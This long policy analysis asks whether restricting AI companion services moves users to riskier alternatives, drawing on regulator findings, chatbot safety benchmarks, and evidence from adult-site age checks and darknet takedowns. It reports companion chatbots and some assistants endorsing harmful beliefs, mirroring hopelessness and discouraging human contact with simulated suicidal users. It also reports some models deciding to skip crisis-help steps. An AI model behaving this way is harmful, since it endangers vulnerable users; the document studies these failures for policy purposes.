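Whether people who switch companions end up worse off depends on r, the harm of an hour on the new service relative to an hour on the old one. Nobody has measured r directly. Researchers and regulators have instead checked which safeguards each service has and tested how chatbots reply to simulated users in distress. On these measures, smaller companion services look worse than Character.AI, while most general assistants look much better. Local models have almost no safeguards, but they have no operator who can exploit the user, and few people have the equipment and skill to run them.

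### Smaller companion services

In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner required four companion services to explain how they had protected children between July and September. Character.AI was the most popular of the four. In a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 5% had used it, compared with 1% for Chai and under 1% each for Chub AI and Nomi. The table summarises the companies' answers, as reported in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

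| Safeguard | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age check | No | No | No | No |
| Directs users to help when it detects self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checks users' messages for self-harm | All models | Some models | No | Half of models |
| Checks the chatbot's replies for self-harm | All relevant models | All but one | No | Some models |
| Staff who work on safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

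All four relied on app-store ratings, users' self-declared ages, or both. Chai's "No" for crisis help is debatable, because the company also told eSafety that a separate model answered flagged messages with self-harm support resources. Nomi had only seven employees and said they shared the safety work.

A teenager who moved from Character.AI to Chub AI in those months would have lost almost every protection in the table. They would also have lost Character.AI's separate version for under-18s, which had stricter filters, fewer characters and a notice after an hour's use. Chub AI offered only community fine-tuned models, which volunteers had adapted and shared publicly. The company said it chose models it thought less likely to produce adult content, but it did not check their output.

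These answers suggest that r was above 1 for teenagers who left Character.AI for one of the other three, but they don't show by how much. eSafety did not test the companies' claims, and a count of models does not show how many conversations each handled. A service with fewer filters may also do better on other measures, as Chai did in De Freitas and colleagues' test of manipulative goodbyes.

The gap may have narrowed since. Chub AI withdrew from Australia in October 2025, although it had earlier responded to some Australian searches with a notice ending "Please use a VPN". Chai stopped offering free chat there in March 2026. Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australians, and Nomi made or planned improvements to its age checks. When a regulator pressures several services at once, displaced users therefore have fewer alternatives with weak safeguards, at least among companies that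 respond.

Weak safeguards are common among AI companion platforms. Qian and colleagues examined the 17 dedicated companion services with more than 500,000 visits a month from the UK. One had neither a privacy policy nor terms of service. Fifteen of the other 16 had weak age verification, and 14 claimed broad rights over what users wrote. Five services had no clear way to report harmful content. In the wider scan of 110 platforms, some sites showed explicit images before asking a visitor's age. Qian and colleagues also suspect that many users recorded as 18 to 24 are younger, since a third of British children have claimed to be adults on social media.

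The scan used data from early 2025, and British enforcement has tightened since then. In January 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating whether Novi Ltd, which runs the AI character service Joi.com, had broken the rules on age checks for pornography (Ofcom, *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance*, 2026). Joi.com had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). The investigation does not establish that Novi broke the law, but it shows that doubts about age checks extend to services with millions of users. The rule covers pornography, so it would not require a service to keep children out of an intense but non-sexual relationship with a chatbot.

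Larger companion apps have many of the same commercial problems as small ones. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 276 dark patterns, designs that steer users against their own interests, in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi (*AI Companions*, 2026). Linky, Paradot and Replika score the user's relationship with a character and use the score to unlock features such as greater "intimacy". An adult who moves from Replika to Linky may therefore face much the same pressure, with r close to 1. The worst alternatives are probably the small sites that court young users with characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026).

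### General assistants

Assistants such as ChatGPT handle a crisis better than most companion apps. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 assistants between March and July 2025. A researcher posed as a teenager with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one with a drug problem. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. They judged 83% of the assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22% of the companions'. Assistants referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations and companions in 11%. Assistants even scored higher for empathy, 93% to 42%.

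*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best basis for estimating r. Researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, created six simulated users who were either thinking about suicide or planning it, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. An AI model played these users in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, GPT-5.4, then counted harmful behaviours in the chatbots' replies, such as endorsing a harmful belief, discouraging human contact or encouraging the user to act.

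The Character.AI figures in the table are averages across three characters (a best friend, a bully and a therapist). Gemini's 4.5 follows from the published averages for the other assistants. The third column gives a rough r for someone who leaves Character.AI.

| Chatbot | Harmful behaviours per conversation | Relative to Character.AI | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 16.1 | 1 | 88% |
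| Replika | 12.0 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 0.75 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5 | 0.28 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 0.13 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 0.09 | 10% |

Moving from Character.AI to ChatGPT would cut the harmful behaviours in such conversations by almost nine tenths, if ChatGPT behaves as GPT-5.5 did in the test. Moving to Grok would cut them by only a quarter, so not all general assistants are safe alternatives. Grok usually recognised that the user was in danger, yet all of its conversations with users planning suicide contained at least five harmful behaviours. Its operator, xAI, has also sold companion characters since July 2025, and Qian and colleagues found that it had no robust age verification.

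Companions may do badly because they are built to agree. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) examines Replika in 25 high-risk scenarios, in which supportive replies that mirrored the user's feelings could reinforce harmful behaviour. Someone who feels hopeless may find such agreement comforting when they most need the chatbot to disagree.

The ratios in the table probably exaggerate the gain for teenagers who lost Character.AI in November 2025. Liao and colleagues ran their tests between May and July 2026, after the company had barred declared minors, so they presumably used the adult version, which had fewer filters than the earlier under-18 version. Among the simulated teenagers who were thinking about suicide but not planning it, companions averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours and assistants 4.2, which gives an r of 0.4.

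The count also gives every harmful behaviour equal weight, although encouraging suicide is much worse than playing down someone's distress. GPT-5.4 may have favoured GPT-5.5, since the same company makes both. The tests cover only suicidal users, so they provide little evidence about dependence or ordinary role-play.

Assistants still often fail safety tests. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, using 22 safety criteria that clinicians helped to write. The models failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. When the researchers added instructions that gave the user's age and told the model to put a teenager's safety first, the failure rate fell to 24.9%. Without these instructions, the rate ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scoring was somewhat strict, because a model failed a criterion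 if it failed in any version of a scenario.

The instructions worked best against the harms people associate with companions. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures on romantic and sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. An assistant told that its user is 14 can therefore be a much safer alternative than one that isn't, which supports age assurance for assistants too. But the instructions did not help models detect indirect signs of suicide risk, which they still missed 52% of the time. The models also failed to respond properly to self-harm in about 75% of the conversations where it came up.

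*DistressBench* (2026), from the company Scale AI, covers 25 models and 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for directing the person to help. Mock and colleagues found that some models planned to skip such steps because a teenager had already refused help.

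Assistants may also hold people's attention for less time. Qian and colleagues estimate that companion-style use of an assistant lasts 46 to 107 seconds per visit, compared with six minutes on apps that mix several kinds of companionship. If a displaced user talks to ChatGPT for a third as long as they talked to Character.AI, the ban has ended two thirds of their use and displaced the rest. Heavy users, however, may keep talking for as long as they did before.

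The average r depends on how displaced users divide between safer and riskier places. In the invented example used earlier to explain the formula, half of all hours move and a ban reduces harm if r is below 1.8. Suppose an hour on an assistant does 0.3 times as much harm as an hour on the old companion, and an hour on a small companion site does twice as much. If the moved hours split evenly between the two, r averages 1.15 and the ban reduces total harm. The ban still reduces total harm if only 12% of the moved hours go to assistants. With these numbers, a few users who choose ChatGPT can offset many who choose something worse, although the average would not show serious harm to individuals.

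### How a local companion works

To run a companion at home, a person needs a chat program, a character description and an open-weight model, which they download once. The description sets out the companion's name, personality, way of speaking and relationship with the user. The model stores nothing between replies, so the program sends it the description and the recent conversation each time to keep the character consistent.

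SillyTavern, a free chat program that volunteers began developing in February 2023, runs on almost any computer. For users who also want to run the language model on their own computer, its documentation recommends a fairly modern graphics card with at least 6 gigabytes of memory. A compressed model needs roughly half a byte per parameter, so such a card can hold a model with about 8 billion parameters. A model with 70 billion would need about 35 gigabytes, more than the graphics card in an ordinary gaming computer has. People with modest equipment therefore have to choose small models or accept very slow replies.

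Skill is the other barrier. SillyTavern's developers describe its "steep learning curve" as part of the fun, but it will not appeal to someone who just wants their companion back. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run open-weight models, in *Open AI in the Wild*. Its members valued privacy, control and freedom from companies' changes and filters, but new users struggled with a confusing array of tools and with models weaker than the commercial ones.

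In the RedNote discussions that Yuan, Wang and colleagues analysed, people who had just lost a companion faced these barriers. When one person advised another to rebuild locally, the reply was "I do not have a computer". Someone else in the thread suggested saving the records now and rebuilding later. A phone is enough to use any hosted companion, but it can run only very small models itself. Many teenagers and people on low incomes have only a phone, a school laptop or a computer that they share with their family.

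Running a local companion took work even for users who had a computer. One user found that theirs seldom started a conversation and that its familiar emotional manner took effort to recreate. Another poster linked the hope of keeping a companion to learning technical skills and earning more money. A local model is therefore a realistic alternative mainly for determined adults.

### How many people run companions at home

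Nobody has published an estimate of how many people use local companions. Lee and colleagues counted 61,408 different commenters on r/LocalLLaMA between March 2023 and January 2025. Even if all of them had a local companion, they would equal only about 0.5% of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users. The real number of local companion users could be lower, because many members run models for programming or out of curiosity, or higher, because most people who read a forum never comment and some users are on other forums.

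Interviews with companion users also suggest that local use is the exception. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) names five participants who moved a companion from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini or Mistral's Le Chat, and one who moved to a local model. Six people are too few to estimate what share of users choose local models, but most of these six chose a hosted service even though they were attached enough to move a companion.

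If local use is this rare, it has little effect on average harm. For example, if 1% of the moved hours go to local models and are five times as harmful as hours on the old service, while the rest have an r of 1, the average r is only 1.04. The effect on particular people could still be serious, especially if the heaviest users are the most willing to learn to run models locally.

### Remote models that look local

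Many companions that people build themselves use a model on a company's servers rather than one on the user's own computer. Programs like SillyTavern work with either, and the user sees the same screen and character. But a company that supplies the model receives every message and can filter it, refuse it or close the account.

Evidence of heavy role-play on open-weight models often describes models run on remote servers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects apps to models from many suppliers, and found that role-play was unexpectedly popular. Chub AI alone used about 17.4 billion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of April 2025, more than OpenRouter's own chatroom, according to *Demand for LLMs* (2025). None of this traffic came from models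 on users' own computers.

Some RedNote users understood the difference between remote and local models. One warned that a companion built on a company's model could still disappear if the company withdrew access. A remote model gives the user more control over the character and the saved conversations, but not the permanence or privacy of a local one. It also means regulators still have a company to deal with.

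### The risks and advantages of a local model

A local companion has no age check, so a 13-year-old who can install it can use it. Nobody watches for signs of a crisis, and the user has nobody to report a harmful reply to. If researchers find a dangerous fault in a model, its developer cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded. Lee and colleagues note that some people also alter open-weight models so that they no longer refuse any request, and share the results.

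The model itself may offer crisis support, but small models can miss the signs. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) measures how well models detect mental health crises in text. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which fit on a modest graphics card, detected 56% to 81% of cases of current, active suicidal thinking, depending on the model. A model with 70 billion parameters detected 91%. Small models have improved since then, and the test didn't measure how a model would reply to a distressed user.

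Even models that are large for home use can respond badly. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of OLMo-2-32b, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. As a user gave more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite further conversation, which is the opposite of what clinicians recommend.

Running a companion on the user's own computer also has advantages. No operator can read the conversations, as some developers in the Bureau's inquiry did. No company trains a new model on what the user confides, sells them greater intimacy or designs messages to keep them talking. The user also won't lose a second companion because an operator goes bankrupt or changes its policy, though they could if the computer fails.

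An adult who wants private fiction could be safer with a local model than with a commercial app, but a suicidal teenager could be in much more danger, because nothing outside the model would step in. No study has run Liao and colleagues' tests on local companions, so any single value of r for them would be a guess.

### Which services a regulator can still reach

A hosted companion depends on other companies, which gives a regulator several ways to act even if the operator is abroad. App stores can check ages or remove the app. Apple announced stricter age checks for adult-rated apps in its Australian store in February 2026, according to eSafety. Payment firms can stop processing subscriptions, and web hosts can stop supplying servers. Ofcom's possible sanctions against Novi include "business disruption measures", according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom probes AI companion chatbot over age checks*.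 Under British law, these can involve court orders that cut a service off from payment firms, advertisers or internet providers. Losing payment processing would have less effect on a site as small as Seewa AI, which has little income to lose.

Someone who connects a chat program on their own computer to a remote model avoids the app store but still needs an account with a marketplace or model supplier. Those companies could check ages or block some uses, although the conversation may look like fiction writing to them.

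The main point of control for local models is the repository from which people download them. In Australia, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) puts these sites in their own category, "model distribution platform". After warnings from eSafety, Hugging Face, the best-known repository, began requiring users to reduce the risk that people will misuse the models they upload to make child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material, Cyber Daily reported. The requirement does not cover emotional dependence or role-play with a chatbot.

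In 2024, the regulator eSafety exempted model repositories from several duties, including a programme of investment in safety technology, after feedback that some of the obligations were disproportionate and infeasible (*Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard*, 2024). GitHub, a site where programmers share code, disputes that it belongs in this category. In a letter published in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), it said that it normally blocks files larger than 100 megabytes, while models usually take up several gigabytes.

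A repository can remove a model or refuse to host it, which would make it harder for newcomers to find. But it can't delete the copies already on people's computers, whose owners can share them.

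## What happened when adult sites had to check ages

No study has tracked AI companion users across services before and after a restriction, but economists have done this for people who watch pornography online. Adult websites are the closest measured comparison to AI companions. They are legal for adults, people mostly use them alone, governments restrict them by age, and users can easily switch to a rival site. Since 2023, half of US states have passed laws requiring these sites to check ages. Where the biggest site then blocked access, people kept about three fifths of their time on the restricted sites by evading the block, moved about a fifth to other sites, and gave up the rest.

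### How state laws led Pornhub to block whole states

Louisiana's law took effect on 1 January 2023, and 24 other states later copied most of it. The laws generally cover websites where at least a third of the content is pornographic. These sites must check a government identity document or use a comparable method, so a box marked "I am over 18" is not enough. In Louisiana, a site that ignores the law can be fined up to $5,000 a day. The US Supreme Court upheld the Texas version in June 2025.

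Pornhub, the most visited adult site, belongs to the Canadian company Aylo. It accepted age checks in Louisiana, where an outside provider confirms only that the visitor is an adult. In almost every other state with a law, it blocked all visitors, including adults. XVideos and XNXX, the next largest video sites, belong to a Czech company and carried on as before. Brown and colleagues suggest that these two relied on the difficulty of suing a foreign company, while Pornhub was too prominent to risk another scandal. From 14 March 2024, Pornhub showed visitors in Texas a notice about the block, while XVideos still worked without any age check.

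### Where the hours went

Brown and colleagues measured the effect using the panel of tracked devices described earlier, which recorded minutes spent on more than 200,000 adult sites from January 2022 to December 2024. They studied 15 states with age-check laws and dated each restriction from the week Pornhub blocked access (for Louisiana, the week the law took effect). They compared devices in these states with devices in states that had no block, or none yet, from 16 weeks before the restriction to eight weeks after it.

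This design is called difference-in-differences. If viewing fell by five minutes in a blocked state and by two minutes elsewhere in the same weeks, the estimated effect of the block is a three-minute drop. The method relies on the two groups following similar trends beforehand, which they mostly did.

By the second month, time on Pornhub had fallen by 54%, while time on XVideos had risen by about a third and on XNXX by a fifth. Viewing across all adult sites fell by 0.5 minutes per device per week, or 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 11%. The fall was only about 3% in the first month, so the effect grew over time. The data stop two months after each block, and habits may have changed later.

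Brown and colleagues then sorted the 25 most popular adult sites into those that restricted access and those that didn't. The table shows what happened to the time people had spent on all 25.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share of all time | Share of time on restricted sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | 49% | – |
| Continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
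| Moved to unrestricted sites | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

The panel cannot detect a VPN directly, so Brown and colleagues infer its use from the time people in blocked states still spent on blocked sites. Some of this time may come from people viewing the notice on Pornhub's front page, or from devices the researchers assigned to the wrong state. If so, the true share that got around the block is lower and the share that stopped is higher. Neither error seems large. People would soon have stopped opening a page that didn't work, yet the remaining time did not shrink over the following weeks. When the researchers kept only devices in areas almost entirely within one state, the estimated fall in total viewing barely changed, from 0.50 minutes to 0.49.

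The stopped share could also be too high if people moved somewhere the study did not count as an adult site. TikTok and Reddit, which carry some pornography, may have gained time, but the estimates are imprecise. Together with the estimate for Twitter, they add up to less than half of the time that disappeared. People may also have switched to private browsing, which the panel misses. Use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that people choose for privacy, did not rise after the blocks, but this is only an indirect check on private browsing.

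Almost all the displaced browsing time went to XVideos and XNXX, the two largest sites still open. The researchers detected no gain for small, obscure sites. This agrees with Hesseling's finding that displaced offenders take the easiest option.

The sample also differs from the typical audience. About 87% of the devices were desktop or laptop computers, whereas Pornhub reports that 92% of its American visits come from phones and tablets. Viewing fell by no more than 15% in any group that Brown and colleagues examined by age, income, sex, device or earlier use, so a different mix of users would probably still show a modest fall. Agarwal and colleagues, whose work Brown and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern in different data. They compared total traffic to 24 popular adult sites in five states with laws and ten without, and found that visits moved to sites without checks and total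 visits fell.

### The break-even for the restricted hours

The formula for a ban's net effect applies here to the restricted hours, which were about half of the total. About 60% of these hours continued through circumvention (c = 0.6), 20% moved to other sites (m = 0.2) and 20% stopped (q = 0.2). If losing access caused no harm and nothing harmful replaced the stopped hours, the break-even relative harm is (1 − 0.6) / 0.2 = 2. The blocks then reduced total harm as long as an hour on the new sites did less than twice as much harm as an hour on the old ones.

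The gain is small even in favourable cases. If the new sites were as harmful as the old ones, harm from the restricted hours would fall by 20%, and harm from all viewing by about 10%. If they were three times as harmful, harm from the restricted hours would rise by 20%.

With these shares, the break-even is 2 − s − 5L. If people replace the stopped hours with something half as harmful (s = 0.5), it falls to 1.5. Loss harm has a much stronger effect, because so few hours stop that there is little benefit to offset it. A loss harm worth 10% of the old harm alone lowers the break-even to 1.5, and one worth 20% lowers it to 1. The block then does net harm if the new sites are even slightly worse than the old ones.

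Nobody has measured r for adult sites. Some of Pornhub's rivals may be less careful than Pornhub, which removed all unverified videos after a newspaper exposed abuse on the site, but Brown and colleagues do not estimate harm. The time people spend on a blocked site after getting around the block may not be harmless either. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, warns that some VPNs, especially free ones, carry serious privacy and security risks, so a person who uses one to evade a block could be worse off than before.

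### What people searched for

Google searches show a similar direction of change, but they measure its size much less precisely. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in states with age-check laws with searches elsewhere. Three months on, searches for Pornhub were about 51% lower than they would otherwise have been, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

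To estimate what would have happened without a state's law, the researchers used a synthetic control, a blend of other states weighted so that its past searches closely match those of the state under study. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists the weights for Louisiana. For Pornhub searches, "synthetic Louisiana" was about 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% Maryland, 15% Illinois and 13% Delaware, with small amounts of five other states. The blend had followed the real Louisiana closely during 2022, so a gap that opened in January 2023 probably came from the law. For the wider group of states, Lang and colleagues used a related method that estimates the trend without the law from patterns that many states share.

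A researcher using a synthetic control could choose the start date, statistical model and other settings that give the most striking answer. Lang and colleagues registered their main choices in advance, then reran the analysis in 800 other ways for each search term. Searches for Pornhub fell in 98% of these runs, searches for XVideos rose in 98.6%, and VPN searches rose in 80.9%. Every run that had the opposite result counted from the day a law passed instead of the day it took effect.

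Pornhub started with about 300 of every 400 searches for the two sites, so a given percentage change in its searches is about three times as large as the same change for XVideos. A 51% fall removes 153 of Pornhub's searches and XVideos gains 48, so the total falls by about a quarter. That looks like a much bigger success than the 8% fall in viewing time that Brown and colleagues measured.

Browsing records are a better guide than search data. A search shows interest in a site but not whether the person got in or how long they stayed, and regular visitors may use a bookmark and never search. Google also assigns searches to a state by internet address, so if a Texan gets around the block with a VPN that runs through California, their searches count as Californian and they appear to have stopped. Searches for VPNs are also a poor measure of how much people use them, because someone can find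 a VPN once and then use it every night. Those searches rose by 23.6%, while circumvention accounted for three fifths of the time spent on restricted sites.

Searches track visits fairly well over time, with correlations with Similarweb's traffic estimates of 0.81 for XVideos and 0.84 for Pornhub. They are useful when no better data exist, as with most companion restrictions. But Google Trends does not divide searches by age, so it provides no more information about children than the browsing panel does.

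### Britain and Europe

Britain has better evidence on children. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required sites that carry pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance, such as an identity document, a credit card check or software that estimates age from a face. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that people completed over 69 million age checks on a sample of 32 adult, social media and dating services between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. It also found that by June 2026, all of the ten most popular adult sites and 64 of the top 100 had checks, and ten more had blocked British visitors.

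Visits to sites that introduced checks fell sharply. Ofcom analysed 17 sites without checks and found that ten gained visitors, including one that grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Total traffic to the 17 sites stayed broadly stable, so the lost visits did not all move there. Some people presumably gave up, but others will have used a VPN or gone to sites outside the sample, and the figures don't show how many did each.

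From October 2025 to March 2026, Ofcom (2026) recorded the sites and apps that 701 children aged 8 to 14 opened on their phones, tablets and computers. In a month, 8% of them, or roughly 56 children, visited at least one adult site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks, while the other half visited sites that showed pornography without checking ages.

About 65% of visits lasted under ten seconds and 87% under thirty, which Ofcom takes as a sign that children were moving from site to site looking for one without an age check. One 14-year-old boy tried 15 adult sites in 25 minutes, switching between them and Google, and finally stayed for a minute and a half on a site without a check. Search engines make such sites easier to find. When Ofcom searched for general pornographic terms, 33% of the first-page results on Google and 54% on Bing led to sites with no protection.

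Five children visited adult sites both in this study and in an earlier one, done before the checks. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. But four of the five visited more different adult sites than before, and one boy went from using only Pornhub to visiting 25 sites. Five children are too few to estimate how common this is, but their visits show that a check can nearly end children's use of one site while the same children continue looking elsewhere.

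Ofcom concludes that age checks work on the sites that have them, but not yet across the whole sector. The tracking study supports that conclusion but does not show how much harm the checks prevented. The 8% excludes children who gave up trying, so the study misses some of the benefit. Ofcom also changed its fieldwork and data processing between the two studies, so the overall rates before and after July 2025 are hard to compare.

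Compliance depends heavily on enforcement. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026, *X-rated Compliance Theater*) visited 154 popular adult sites through connections in four countries. They found age checks on 69 sites when connecting from the UK, 38 from France, seven from Germany and four from Italy. Germany has required age checks since 2002 (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*), so a long-standing law does not guarantee that sites obey it.

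Ofcom has opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services. Of these services, 73% then introduced age checks or blocked British visitors. Ofcom has also fined seven providers between £50,000 and £1.35 million each. However, a quarter or fewer of the lower-traffic sites have checks, compared with about 90% of the higher-traffic ones, and a site that ignores the law can gain the visitors that its competitors lose.

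### Whether adults' behaviour says anything about children

Defenders of age checks object that most of this research measures the wrong people. The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, argues that adults' use of VPNs is legal and irrelevant to a policy aimed at children. Its *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* cites an Ofcom estimate that Britain had 250,000 more daily VPN users after the checks began, and points out that many of them would be adults.

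The association is right that the 59% who carried on, measured in hours, is not the failure rate of a child-protection law. The same reasoning also removes some of the evidence for the law. If only children's viewing counts as harmful, the hours adults gave up are not a benefit, and the laws' apparent 10% reduction in viewing doesn't show whether they worked. The laws can still harm adults, since Pornhub shut them out along with children, and an adult who moves to a worse site or a risky VPN is worse off. The effects on adults and children therefore need to be assessed separately.

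The American data are mixed on whether children respond to age checks as adults do. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and teenagers may resemble them. On home computers, however, viewing fell more in households with children than in those without, which could mean that children gave up more readily than adults. Brown and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive, and the differences are barely statistically significant.

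British surveys suggest that relatively few children use VPNs to evade age checks. A quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*. But Ofcom found that only 5% said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. This does not fit well with the Phoenix Center's claim that minors are especially adept at using VPNs, which it uses to argue that the laws may restrict adults more than children.

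The 5%, however, is a share of all children, including those who never wanted to see adult content, while the 59% from the American panel is a share of the time spent by people who did. If 15% of teenagers wanted to get past a check, for example, 5% of all teenagers would be a third of that group. Some children will also not have admitted it, as Ofcom acknowledges.

Older teenagers may be the hardest to keep out. The tracking study covered children only up to age 14, but Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) reports that more than one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds were using three of the most popular dating apps in December 2025, despite age checks meant to exclude them. Many dating services have since started to improve their checks. Dating apps are arguably a better comparison for AI companions than pornography is, since a teenager who wants a relationship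 has more reason to keep trying than one who is curious about a video.

The reply is a good reason not to apply the American percentages directly to children, but it doesn't establish that age checks protect them. The British evidence suggests that checks stop some children aged 8 to 14, and that about half of those who still visit adult sites reach one that doesn't check ages.

### What carries over to companions

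People can switch companion platforms about as easily as adult sites, and compliance is uneven in both markets. When Character.AI barred teenagers, its rivals stayed open, just as XVideos did when Pornhub closed. If companion users behave like Pornhub's, most of those who move will go to the next biggest services. The safeguards on PolyBuzz, Chai and the general assistants would then matter more for r than those on a site with a few hundred users.

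VPNs are less useful against most companion restrictions. They get around Pornhub's block because it depends on location, so they could also help someone evade a state law if the operator applies it only to visitors from that state. But they can't restore a service that has shut down, and they are little help against an age bar that judges users by their accounts. Circumvention is therefore likely to be lower after a shutdown, but the American data don't show what the VPN users would have done without a VPN. If all of their hours had moved to other sites, 80% of the restricted hours would have moved and the break-even r would be 1.25. If all of them had stopped, 20% would have moved and the break-even would be 5. An even split would leave it at 2.

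The largest difference between adult sites and companions is attachment. Few people are likely to grieve over losing access to Pornhub, so it is reasonable to leave L, the harm from the loss, at zero for adult sites. That is not reasonable for companions, and if a ban stopped as few hours of use as the age checks did in the American states, even a modest loss harm could cancel the benefit. Attachment could also change the share of hours that stops, since some Doubao users gave up after losing a companion and others worked hard to rebuild it.

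## What darknet market takedowns did to the drug trade

A darknet market is a website where people trade illegal goods, mostly drugs, without revealing who they are. Users reach it through Tor, software that hides their location, and pay in Bitcoin or another cryptocurrency. Otherwise it works much like eBay. Sellers list their products, buyers leave ratings, and the market usually holds each payment until the buyer confirms delivery.

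Police have closed many darknet markets since 2013. Others closed when their operators stole the money they were holding, which users call an exit scam. Most closures come without warning on a known date, so researchers can compare trade just before and just after. The records are unusually good, because buyers rate most of their purchases and anyone can read the ledger of Bitcoin payments. These trade records help researchers estimate how much drug use moves elsewhere after a closure, but are of little help in estimating how harmful that use is afterwards.

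### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

The first large darknet market, Silk Road, opened in early 2011, and the FBI shut it down on 2 October 2013. Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin (2017), in *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets*, counted drug listings before and after. Silk Road had just under 9,000 when it closed, and three smaller markets had 5,174 between them. One of the three, Sheep Marketplace, nearly doubled its listings in the second half of October and then disappeared with its users' money. A replacement, Silk Road 2, opened 34 days after the original closed. By April 2014 the main markets had about 32,000 listings, 128% more than before the takedown.

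The closure may not have caused this growth. Silk Road had only 343 drug listings in May 2011, so online drug trading was already expanding fast. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that news of the takedown also advertised the trade to people who had never heard of it. An earlier study by the sociologist Isak Ladegaard, reported in WIRED, found higher sales in weeks with more news coverage of darknet drug sites, even when the news was about police action.

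In November 2014, police from 17 countries closed Silk Road 2 and several other markets in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, followed five markets for 62 weeks around the operation. Police closed three (Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra) and left two open (Agora and Evolution). The researchers grouped dealers by where they had sold in the five weeks before the operation, then checked which of them were selling on Agora or Evolution afterwards.

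| Where the dealer sold before | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both kinds | 86% | 88% | 89% |

Sales also fell on the two markets that police had not touched. Across all the markets, the number of customer ratings, a proxy for sales, fell for about nine weeks and then climbed well past its old level, while prices never rose.

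*Crime displacement in digital drug markets* (Ladegaard, 2019) used data collected daily from Silk Road 2, Evolution and Agora. Of the 672 sellers active on Silk Road 2 shortly before it closed, 298 went on selling on Evolution and 357 on Agora. Some sold on both, so the two counts can't be added, but the Agora count alone means at least 53% of the sellers carried on.

Ladegaard suggests that the two studies disagree because they covered different markets and because Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on another researcher's irregular snapshots, which were too patchy for formal statistical tests. The two studies also counted different people. The 8% covers only dealers who had no account on a surviving market, while Ladegaard counted everyone on Silk Road 2, apparently including those who already sold on Agora or Evolution. Most of the sellers who carried on may have kept using accounts they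 already had.

Some of the missing dealers may have come back under new names. Probably not many did so on Agora or Evolution, because the number of new dealers signing up there fell and did not pick up again until the start of 2015. The rest may have joined smaller markets, returned to selling in person or stopped selling.

After Silk Road 2 closed, its former sellers took in about $5.6 million a month on Agora and Evolution combined, compared with $6.56 million a month for all of Silk Road 2 before the closure. Some of them would have earned part of this on the other sites anyway, so the comparison overstates how much trade moved.

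Darknet markets lost sellers after an exit scam as well as after police action. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* tracked 39 markets from October 2013 to November 2015 and estimated a drop of 627 sellers after Onymous and 910 after Evolution, by then the largest market, closed in an exit scam in March 2015. Even so, Bhaskar and colleagues found that within three months of the leading site closing, whether because of police or a scam, the overall market was at least as big as before.

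### Who moves, and where they go

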